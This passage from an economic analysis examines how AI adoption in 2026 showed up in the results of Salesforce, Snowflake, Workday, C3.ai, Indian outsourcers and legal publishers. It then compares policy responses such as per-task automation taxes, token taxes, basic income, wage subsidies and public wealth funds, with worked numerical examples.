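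Much of Salesforce's recovery came in one day, when its shares jumped 22.6 per cent after it reported its results, according to Sirois (2026), in *AI Isn't Eating SaaS*. Revenue had grown by 10.8 per cent, and sales of its AI agents had reached an annual rate of $1.5 billion, up more than 240 per cent. Before the results, the shares were down about 20 per cent for the year when Henriques (2026) defended the company in late August, in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*. The title uses investors' nickname for the sell-off, which comes from SaaS, or software as a service, meaning software that customers rent over the internet.

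The results were weaker than the jump suggests. The agents provided only about 3 per cent of Salesforce's revenue. Gains on investments accounted for $2.53 of its $5.90 in earnings per share, and Sirois attributes only $100 million of the increase in its annual revenue forecast to growth in the existing business. ServiceNow's results were stronger, with revenue up 24 per cent, although some federal customers had bought earlier than expected.

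The index also recovered more fully than many of the companies in it. Shares in three cybersecurity companies, CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, had more than doubled by October because businesses were spending heavily on security. Salesforce was down about 27 per cent for the year in mid-February, according to Bove (2026) in *Investor Dan Ives says the tech selloff that has been spooking markets*, and by about the same amount in early December, according to 刘. Some of the autumn fall may have had little to do with software. MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026) describes technology investors as worried about the leadership of the chip maker Nvidia, the financing of data centres, and closer scrutiny of AI after the midterm elections.

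### The results reported in November and December

Four software companies with different products and pricing reported very different results for their latest quarters. The table draws on 刘 for Snowflake and C3.ai, Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) for Salesforce, and Riley's *Workday shares fall as soft subscription forecast overshadows third-quarter beat* (2026) for Workday.

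| Company | Revenue | Growth over the year | Company's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake | $1.74 billion | 43% | Product revenue up 39% for the full year |
| Salesforce | $11.63 billion | 13% | Up 8–10% next quarter |
| Workday | $2.71 billion | 11.2% | Subscriptions up 10% next quarter |
| C3.ai | $53 million | −29% | Withdrawn |

Snowflake charges by use, so a customer's bill can rise even if the customer hires nobody. Snowflake's product revenue grew by 45 per cent, up from 29 per cent a year earlier, and existing customers spent 29 per cent more than the year before. Snowflake charged by use in both years, so the faster growth is good evidence that AI is increasing demand.

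The gap between Snowflake and Salesforce is weaker evidence than it seems that charging by use is better than charging by seat. Snowflake is much smaller, and it sells storage and computing, which agents need in bulk. Excluding $470 million from Informatica, a data management company it had bought, Salesforce added nearly $0.9 billion of quarterly revenue over the year, while Snowflake added about $0.5 billion. ServiceNow grew by 24 per cent with about half of its net new business coming from seats. Snowflake's growth is also expensive. It has promised to spend several billion dollars on Microsoft's cloud over about five years, and its latest earnings missed forecasts, although its shares rose (Wheatley, 2026, *Snowflake's shares surge as strong revenue growth and guidance outweigh earnings miss*).

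Salesforce forecasts slower growth next quarter largely because most of Informatica's revenue will then be in both years' figures. Without Informatica, Salesforce's revenue grew by about 9 per cent, so growth of 8 to 10 per cent next quarter would mean that the business was growing at much the same rate as before. The forecast still sent the shares down by more than 10 per cent after hours, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*.

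Salesforce's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell by 33 per cent to $1.5 billion. This is weak evidence that customers are leaving, because one quarter's cash flow depends a good deal on when bills fall due, and Salesforce's operating margin rose from 21.3 to 22.8 per cent. Earnings per share are also a poor guide. They rose by 13 per cent although net income fell by 2.5 per cent, because share buybacks had cut the number of shares by about 14 per cent.

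C3.ai, which was already selling AI applications to large businesses, did worst. It has now folded those applications into a tool that customers use to build their own, and it says the change has made its results harder to predict. Its decline fits the fear that AI makes ready-made programs easier to replace, but it is not evidence that C3.ai's customers employ fewer people.

### The search for lost seats

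Workday should notice a fall in its customers' employment sooner than most vendors, because the fees for its personnel and finance software depend largely on how many people a customer employs. Its subscription revenue still grew by 12.8 per cent. But according to Riley's report, while the revenue customers have committed to for the next 12 months grew by 12.3 per cent, total committed revenue grew by only 6.1 per cent, which means that commitments beyond the next year grew by about 3 per cent. Customers may expect to employ fewer people, but they may also want shorter contracts while they find out what AI can do.

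None of the four companies is reported to have blamed its results on customers' layoffs, and Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, called seats "durable". This is only modestly reassuring, because vendors have little reason to volunteer bad news about seats, and smaller vendors may be doing worse. Benioff also said that Salesforce had lengthened its contracts, which would delay any loss of seats.

Salesforce's revenue could be growing even if it were not selling more seats. Sales of its AI agents grew from an annual rate of about $440 million to $1.5 billion in the year to August, which added roughly $265 million to quarterly revenue, or 2.6 percentage points of growth. The remaining six points or so of its 9 per cent underlying growth reflect changes in seats, prices and everything else. If average prices rose by 3 per cent, Salesforce sold about 3 per cent more seats and other non-agent products.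 If prices rose by 6 per cent, the volume of those sales was roughly flat. If prices rose by 9 per cent, as Gartner's forecast for the whole industry implies, the volume fell by nearly 3 per cent.

Even a fall in seats would not prove that AI had displaced workers, since customers may be hiring less for other reasons or letting their staff work through an AI assistant. Salesforce now lets people update Salesforce records from ChatGPT, after similar connections for Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. To measure displacement, a vendor would have to compare customers that replaced staff with AI against similar customers that did not, at the same price per seat. Workday could probably do this, since its customers keep their personnel records in its software.

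The effect of AI layoffs on software sales would be very hard to see at present. If everyone in Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 AI layoffs had used $3,000 of software a year, like the analysts in the opening example, vendors would have lost $624 million a year, or about 0.2 per cent of Rampell's $300 billion for enterprise software. If AI had displaced 500,000 people, the loss would be 0.5 per cent. Price rises or a single acquisition could easily hide either amount. If AI had displaced five million, vendors would have lost about 5 per cent, but the layoffs would probably have shown up in the unemployment rate first.

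The 2026 results are evidence against mass displacement, but they offer little evidence about whether per-seat pricing would survive it. The investors who sold in February were probably wrong about the speed of the change, though they may yet be right about its direction. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Jose that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres will be running.

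### Indian outsourcers

Shares in Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and Infosys, two of India's largest outsourcing companies, also fell in February. Outsourcers have more to lose than software vendors because their clients pay them for people's work. Suppose a bank pays an outsourcer $10 million a year for 200 engineers, and AI agents take over 30 per cent of the engineers' hours. If the bank pays by the hour, the outsourcer loses $3 million a year. A vendor that charged $3,000 for each engineer's software would lose $180,000 if 60 of them left.

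An outsourcer with a fixed-price contract might do very well at first. Suppose it earns a profit of $3 million on the $10 million contract, and each engineer costs it $35,000. If it replaces 60 engineers with agents that cost $500,000 a year, its costs fall from $7 million to $5.4 million and its profit rises to $4.6 million. But when the contract comes up for renewal, a rival with the same agents can bid $7.7 million and still earn a 30 per cent margin. If the outsourcer matches that price, its profit falls to $2.3 million, less than it earned before it used agents.

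| | Before AI | Until renewal | After renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 million | $10.0 million | $7.7 million |
| Costs | $7.0 million | $5.4 million | $5.4 million |
| Profit | $3.0 million | $4.6 million | $2.3 million |

High profits at an outsourcer can therefore be an early sign of displacement. Revenue and headcount together are a better measure. If revenue holds up while headcount falls, AI may be doing more of the work, but if both fall, clients may simply be cutting their budgets. Lower prices may also bring in more work, since many banks have put off replacing old programs. Indian shares fell within days of Anthropic's release, so the drop is evidence of what investors feared, and the software companies' recovery is a reason to treat that evidence with caution.

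### Legal and professional publishers

Thomson Reuters earns about half its revenue from lawyers. In the quarter before the sell-off, that was roughly $730 million of $1.46 billion. It sells a database of legal material and tools for working with it. The tools are more at risk, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*. That seems right, because an AI model can draft a contract without Thomson Reuters but needs a reliable source to check whether a court has overturned a precedent. If a law firm employed fewer junior lawyers, fewer people might search the database while the firm's AI agents searched it more often. Whether Thomson Reuters gained would then depend on whether it charged per user or per search.

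The company's results in February were largely in line with forecasts, and it raised its dividend, yet the shares fell another 5.6 per cent that day. By the Tuesday they were already down 33 per cent for the year, after losing about 22 per cent in 2025, so they had lost nearly half their value in 13 months. As with Salesforce, investors were reacting to the demand they expected in future, in this case from lawyers.

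Three weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic presented the publishers as partners. It showed how Thomson Reuters had used Claude to rebuild its legal assistant, and LexisNexis, RELX's legal business, added Anthropic's legal plugin to its AI product. Law Gazette reports that Thomson Reuters' shares gained 11 per cent and RELX's 5.5 per cent. Thomson Reuters' gain would recover less than half of the 20 per cent it had lost in the first week of February. The partnerships make it less likely that Anthropic will replace the publishers outright, but they don't determine how Anthropic and the publishers will split what lawyers pay.

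### Staffing firms and office landlords

AI should affect recruitment firms before software vendors, because recruiters earn fees when employers hire. In the earlier example based on French figures, the employer's hiring fell by 28 per cent but the number of young staff fell by only 1 per cent. A recruiter paid per hire would lose 28 per cent of its fees from that employer. A software vendor would lose 1 per cent of its seats, and a landlord would lose nothing until the lease expired.

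Recruiters' revenue also falls when hiring slows for other reasons, so a bad year for them is weak evidence of AI's effect. Comparing their fees across jobs would be more informative. If fees for placing junior programmers fell much faster than fees for placing nurses, and the gap widened as AI agents improved, AI would be a likely cause. Revenue at agencies that supply temporary office staff should be even more sensitive, because clients pay by the hour and can stop using them within days.

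Office landlords would be among the slowest to lose income. If a landlord's leases last ten years, a tenth expire each year, and every tenant takes 30 per cent less space on renewal, the landlord loses about 3 per cent of its rent in the first year. Remote work has reduced demand for offices in the same gradual way since 2020, and AI companies rent offices too. Job losses among knowledge workers would therefore show up in rents later than almost anywhere else, even though a landlord with half-empty buildings and a large mortgage could be among the businesses hurt most.

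## Policies meant to keep demand up

A government worried that demand would fall could discourage firms from replacing workers, or it could let them automate freely and give part of the gain to people who would spend it. The choice depends mostly on whether firms automate too much, or automate about the right amount but leave the income with people who save it.

### Six policies in the layoff trap

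Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies in their model, in which each firm ignores the sales other firms lose because of its layoffs. The table applies their formulas to the earlier example, where a person costs $100 per task, AI costs $30, and displaced workers recover $30 of each $100 they lose.

| Policy | Share of tasks firms automate | Share with the highest joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 35% |
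| Retraining that doubles what displaced workers recover | 68% | 50% |
| Workers own the firms and receive all profits | 63.6% | 35% |
| Five of the ten firms agree to hold back | 52.5% (members), 66.5% (others) | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 66.5% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 66.5% | 35% |
| Tax of $31.50 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

Retraining narrows the gap, even though it leads firms to automate slightly more. Displaced workers who find better jobs keep spending, so replacing them does less harm.

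Giving workers shares has little effect even when they own everything, and firms wouldn't do it voluntarily because they would get back too little of the profit they gave up. If a firm with nine rivals gives its workers a dollar of profit, the workers spend 50 cents of it in the sector, and the firm gets back 5 cents. A profit tax doesn't change how much a firm automates. A firm that keeps 75 cents of each dollar of profit still earns the most by automating 66.5 per cent of its tasks, just as it would without the tax.

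Agreements among firms break down because each member gains by leaving. Bargaining between a firm and its own staff doesn't solve the problem either, because rivals, who take no part in the talks, bear most of the lost sales. Legally required severance pay would be more effective. By the same formulas, severance of about $33 per automated task would make automation expensive enough to lower the ten firms' automation rate to 35 per cent. The money would go to the person who lost the work.

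### The tax per automated task

A tax of τ on each automated task lowers a firm's saving from s to s − τ, so the firm automates a share (s − τ − ℓ/N)/k. The share with the highest joint profit is (s − ℓ)/k, and the two are equal when

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N).

A firm that automates a task thus pays for the sales its rivals lose as a result. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm they do to others. In the example, the lost sales ℓ are 0.35 of a wage. With ten firms, nine tenths of that loss falls on rivals, so the tax τ is 0.35 × 0.9, or 0.315 of a wage. This comes to $31.50 on a task that the AI does for $30.

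Whether the tax helps firms depends on what the government does with the revenue. A firm with 1,000 tasks would pay $11,025 in tax. If the government returned that as a lump sum, the firm would be $6,125 better off than if no firm had automated. Without the tax, it would be $1,164 better off. If the government kept the money, the firm would be $4,900 worse off than if no firm had automated.

Falk and Tsoukalas prefer to spend the revenue on retraining displaced workers and replacing their lost wages. The tax could then be lower, because those workers would spend more. If the tax on each task went to the person who used to do it, a tax of about $22 would be enough, and the best rate of automation would rise to 46 per cent.

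The $31.50 figure is unreliable because it leaves out what buyers save when prices fall. On the fuller accounting described earlier, in which the waste comes from people being idle or in worse jobs, the right tax is (1 − η)w − ℓ/N. That is $66.50 in this example, enough to stop automation completely. If displaced workers recovered 70 per cent of their pay in new jobs, the right tax would be $28.50. A government would have to set the rate before it knew how much of their pay those workers would recover.

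### Whether basic income could restore demand

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everybody, whether or not they work. In the model, it adds the same amount to spending however much firms automate. It therefore doesn't affect a firm's decision to automate one more task, which depends on how much the firm would save and how many sales it would lose by doing so.

Government payments to workers could still restore demand. In the example, displaced workers lose a total of $465,500, net of what they recover, and the sector's sales fall by half that amount. If the government divided $465,500 equally among all 10,000 workers, each would get $46.55, and sales would return to their original level even with firms still automating 66.5 per cent of tasks. If outside buyers spent $1 million, as assumed earlier, a tax of about 63 per cent on the firms' profits would cover the cost. Owners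 would keep about $279,000, compared with $500,000 before automation. A displaced worker would have $76.55, and an employed worker would have $146.55.

In *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, objects that Falk and Tsoukalas get their result by treating basic income as a constant. He argues that a guaranteed income would let people retrain or wait for a good job, which would raise η. He cites research finding that Alaska's annual dividend to residents had no effect on overall employment. This is some evidence that people don't stop working, but it doesn't show that displaced workers find better jobs, and the dividend is far smaller than a living income.

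The two sides disagree less than Santens's title suggests. Falk and Tsoukalas say their result doesn't apply to every kind of basic income, and they call basic income a complement to a tax on automation. Santens would also tax automation, but only to pay for a basic income, because he doesn't want to slow automation down.

### Wage subsidies and public ownership

To avoid the slump while keeping the automation, Fornaro and Wolf propose that the government pay a small part of firms' wage bills, or cut payroll taxes, and recover the cost through a lump-sum tax on owners. In their example, labour's share of income fell by three points and output dropped from 100 to 93 when the central bank held interest rates fixed. With the same equations and parameters, a subsidy of about 2.1 per cent of wages would produce full employment, with output at 107, and would cost about 1.2 per cent of output. The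 model responds as strongly to subsidies as to interest rates, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

A subsidy of about 2.2 per cent would also help with inflation. In the first year of the boom, it would lower the cost of labour to the level needed for full employment, so prices would not have to rise to cut real wages. But if the economy is already at full employment, workers' extra spending leads the central bank to raise interest rates, and firms invest less.

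Fornaro and Wolf assume the subsidy is too small to change which tasks firms automate. A 2.1 per cent subsidy would lower the automation rate by only about two percentage points. A large subsidy would work much like Falk and Tsoukalas's tax. Paying firms $31.50 for each task a person still does would also lower the rate to 35 per cent.

Wage subsidies are of little use if hardly anyone earns wages. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a 5 per cent subsidy would raise workers' income from 57 to 60 per cent of output. If labour's share had fallen to 5 per cent, as in Imas's example, the subsidy would have to cover about 92 per cent of wages to reach the same 60 per cent. Imas prefers a public wealth fund, which would own shares on behalf of the whole population and pay them dividends. People could not sell their stakes, because anyone who did might end up with neither wages nor dividends. In his example,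 the fund would have to pay out about 55 per cent of all capital income to return output to 100, if people spent 90 cents of each dollar.

Imas thinks a fund would discourage investment less than taxes on profits or on AI companies. That depends on how the government gets the shares. His examples, Alaska and the United Arab Emirates, had oil money. A government without it would have to pay for the shares through taxes or borrowing, or take them from their owners.

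The recommendations differ because the problem has a different cause in each model. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, prices fall until firms sell everything they make, so extra spending can't put idle people to work. The mistake is each firm's decision to automate. Fornaro and Wolf assume that automation is worthwhile but that wages and interest rates adjust too little, so extra spending creates jobs. In Imas's example, almost no jobs are left to protect or subsidise.

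### Objections to taxing automation

A tax on automated tasks would be difficult to apply because such tasks are hard to define. For example, a company that starts with seven analysts and some AI agents has not replaced anyone, even though an older rival might employ ten analysts for the same work. Several proposals would therefore tax the use of AI instead, often by the token. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such a tax is unusually easy to audit.

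*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig 2026) quotes critics of a per-token tax, who argue that AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens and so could reduce the count without doing less work. Token prices have also fallen roughly 200-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed tax of 10 cents on a dollar's worth of tokens would be 20 times their price a year later. *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar 2026) proposes measuring computing power as well as tokens. Taxing the value of sales would avoid both problems, but any tax on AI use also falls on a programmer who uses AI and keeps her job.

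Falk and Tsoukalas argue that even an imprecise tax would help. In their model, a tax half the ideal size would achieve three-quarters of the possible gain in profits, if firms got the revenue back. This is a good response to uncertainty about the rate, but a weaker response to the risk that the government taxes the wrong activity.

A tax on AI could also prevent useful productivity gains. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, find that a fixed tax designed for AI that replaces labour does great harm if AI turns out to make workers more valuable. They propose raising the tax when real wages fall and turning it into a subsidy when real wages rise. But real hourly pay in America fell by about 0.7 per cent in the year to November 2026, so this rule would call for a tax even though AI was probably not the main cause. Choi and Connell would let an independent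 body set the rate, perhaps according to how much unemployment AI had caused, but researchers have struggled to measure that.

*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) presents a model in which taxing AI becomes worthwhile when people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual work.

Casar argues more modestly that the tax system should stop favouring machines. An American employer pays payroll tax of up to 7.65 per cent on wages and nothing comparable on AI. An equal tax on AI would add less than $8 to the cost of a $100 task, so it would slow automation much less than Falk and Tsoukalas's tax.

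Firms might also move the work abroad. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international agreements or a charge at the border, as some governments have planned for carbon. A border charge would be difficult to apply to services, because customs officers can't measure AI's share of an imported legal memo the way they can weigh imported steel.

### Objections to transfers

The main objections to basic income are its cost and its dependence on taxing people and companies that can leave. In Wossnig's simulations, a government that promises everyone an income stays solvent if it collects enough tax, but otherwise its debt grows faster than its economy.

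Countries that import AI have a harder time taxing the income from it. Suppose a British bank pays an American AI company $10 million a year. If the company books its profit in the United States, Britain collects little corporation tax on it. A 3 per cent tax on sales made in Britain would raise $300,000 a year. Wossnig finds that importing countries can tax much of this income only through taxes of this kind or taxes withheld from payments leaving the country.

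The United States has most of the owners, so it has more to tax. They could leave too, but Wossnig uses an estimate that each percentage point of wealth tax drives away only about 2 per cent of the richest. Legal avoidance causes a smaller loss in his model, reducing taxable wealth by about 0.75 per cent for each point of tax. The model assumes that the economy always produces as much as it can, so it helps show who can pay for a basic income but not how much demand would recover.

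### Proposals in 2026

In the United States, most of the proposals are still bills or ideas.

| Proposal | Main measure | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Tax on AI companies pays for public jobs | Went to two House committees in August |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Public takes half of large AI companies | Senate bill, no co-sponsors by late September |
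| AI Horizon Fund | Three technology taxes pay for benefits and job programmes | Senate bill, no co-sponsors by late September |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Better tracking of AI layoffs, study of retraining | Senate bill with sponsors from both parties |
| Training tax credit | 30% of AI training costs, up to $2,500 per employee | House bill with sponsors from both parties |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Every citizen gets a stake in AI's growth | Company policy paper |
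| Virginia's data-centre tax | Tax on electricity use | State lawmakers have approved it |

Bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Virginia's tax has got furthest, but Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, link it to concern about data centres' effects on communities, not about consumer demand. They also describe research suggesting that South Korea's "robot tax", a change to a tax credit for automation, may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs.

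Representative Greg Casar introduced the first bill in the table, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 6 August. While unemployment is 5 per cent or less, AI companies would pay 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their AI revenue, whichever is higher (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The rates would rise with unemployment.

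At these rates the tax would hardly slow automation. Three per cent of a $30 task is 90 cents, which would lower the ten firms' automation by less than one percentage point. The jobs programme matters more. It would pay for work such as building houses and caring for children and the elderly, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Unlike a cash payment, paid work also addresses idleness. But a 3 per cent tax on the $100 billion a year that Anthropic and OpenAI were earning in July would raise $3 billion, enough for about 43,000 jobs at average American pay.

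Senator Bernie Sanders would take half the shares of each large AI company for a public fund. He expects dividends of about $1,000 a person at first, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). For about 340 million Americans, that is $340 billion a year. The fund could pay out 5 per cent of its value annually, so it would need to hold about $6.8 trillion in shares. Because it would own half of each company, the companies would have to be worth about $13.6 trillion, nine times Anthropic's valuation in November. The money would also have to come from the companies' dividends, and Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter.

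If the fund paid each person $1,000 and people spent 90 cents of each dollar, spending would rise by about $306 billion. That would roughly replace the spending lost if a tenth of knowledge workers' wages disappeared. But an analyst who lost a $116,800 salary would get only $1,000.

President Trump has also raised the idea of giving the public a share in AI companies. Amodei has said that taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced demand for labour. OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer when Osmonbekov asked whether they supported the proposed taxes or public ownership.

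Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would do more for a household that had just lost a salary. It would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 per cent of previous pay for 26 weeks, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The analyst would receive $43,800 over that period, more than the $35,000 the household would normally spend. The benefits would then stop, even if the analyst's next job paid much less.
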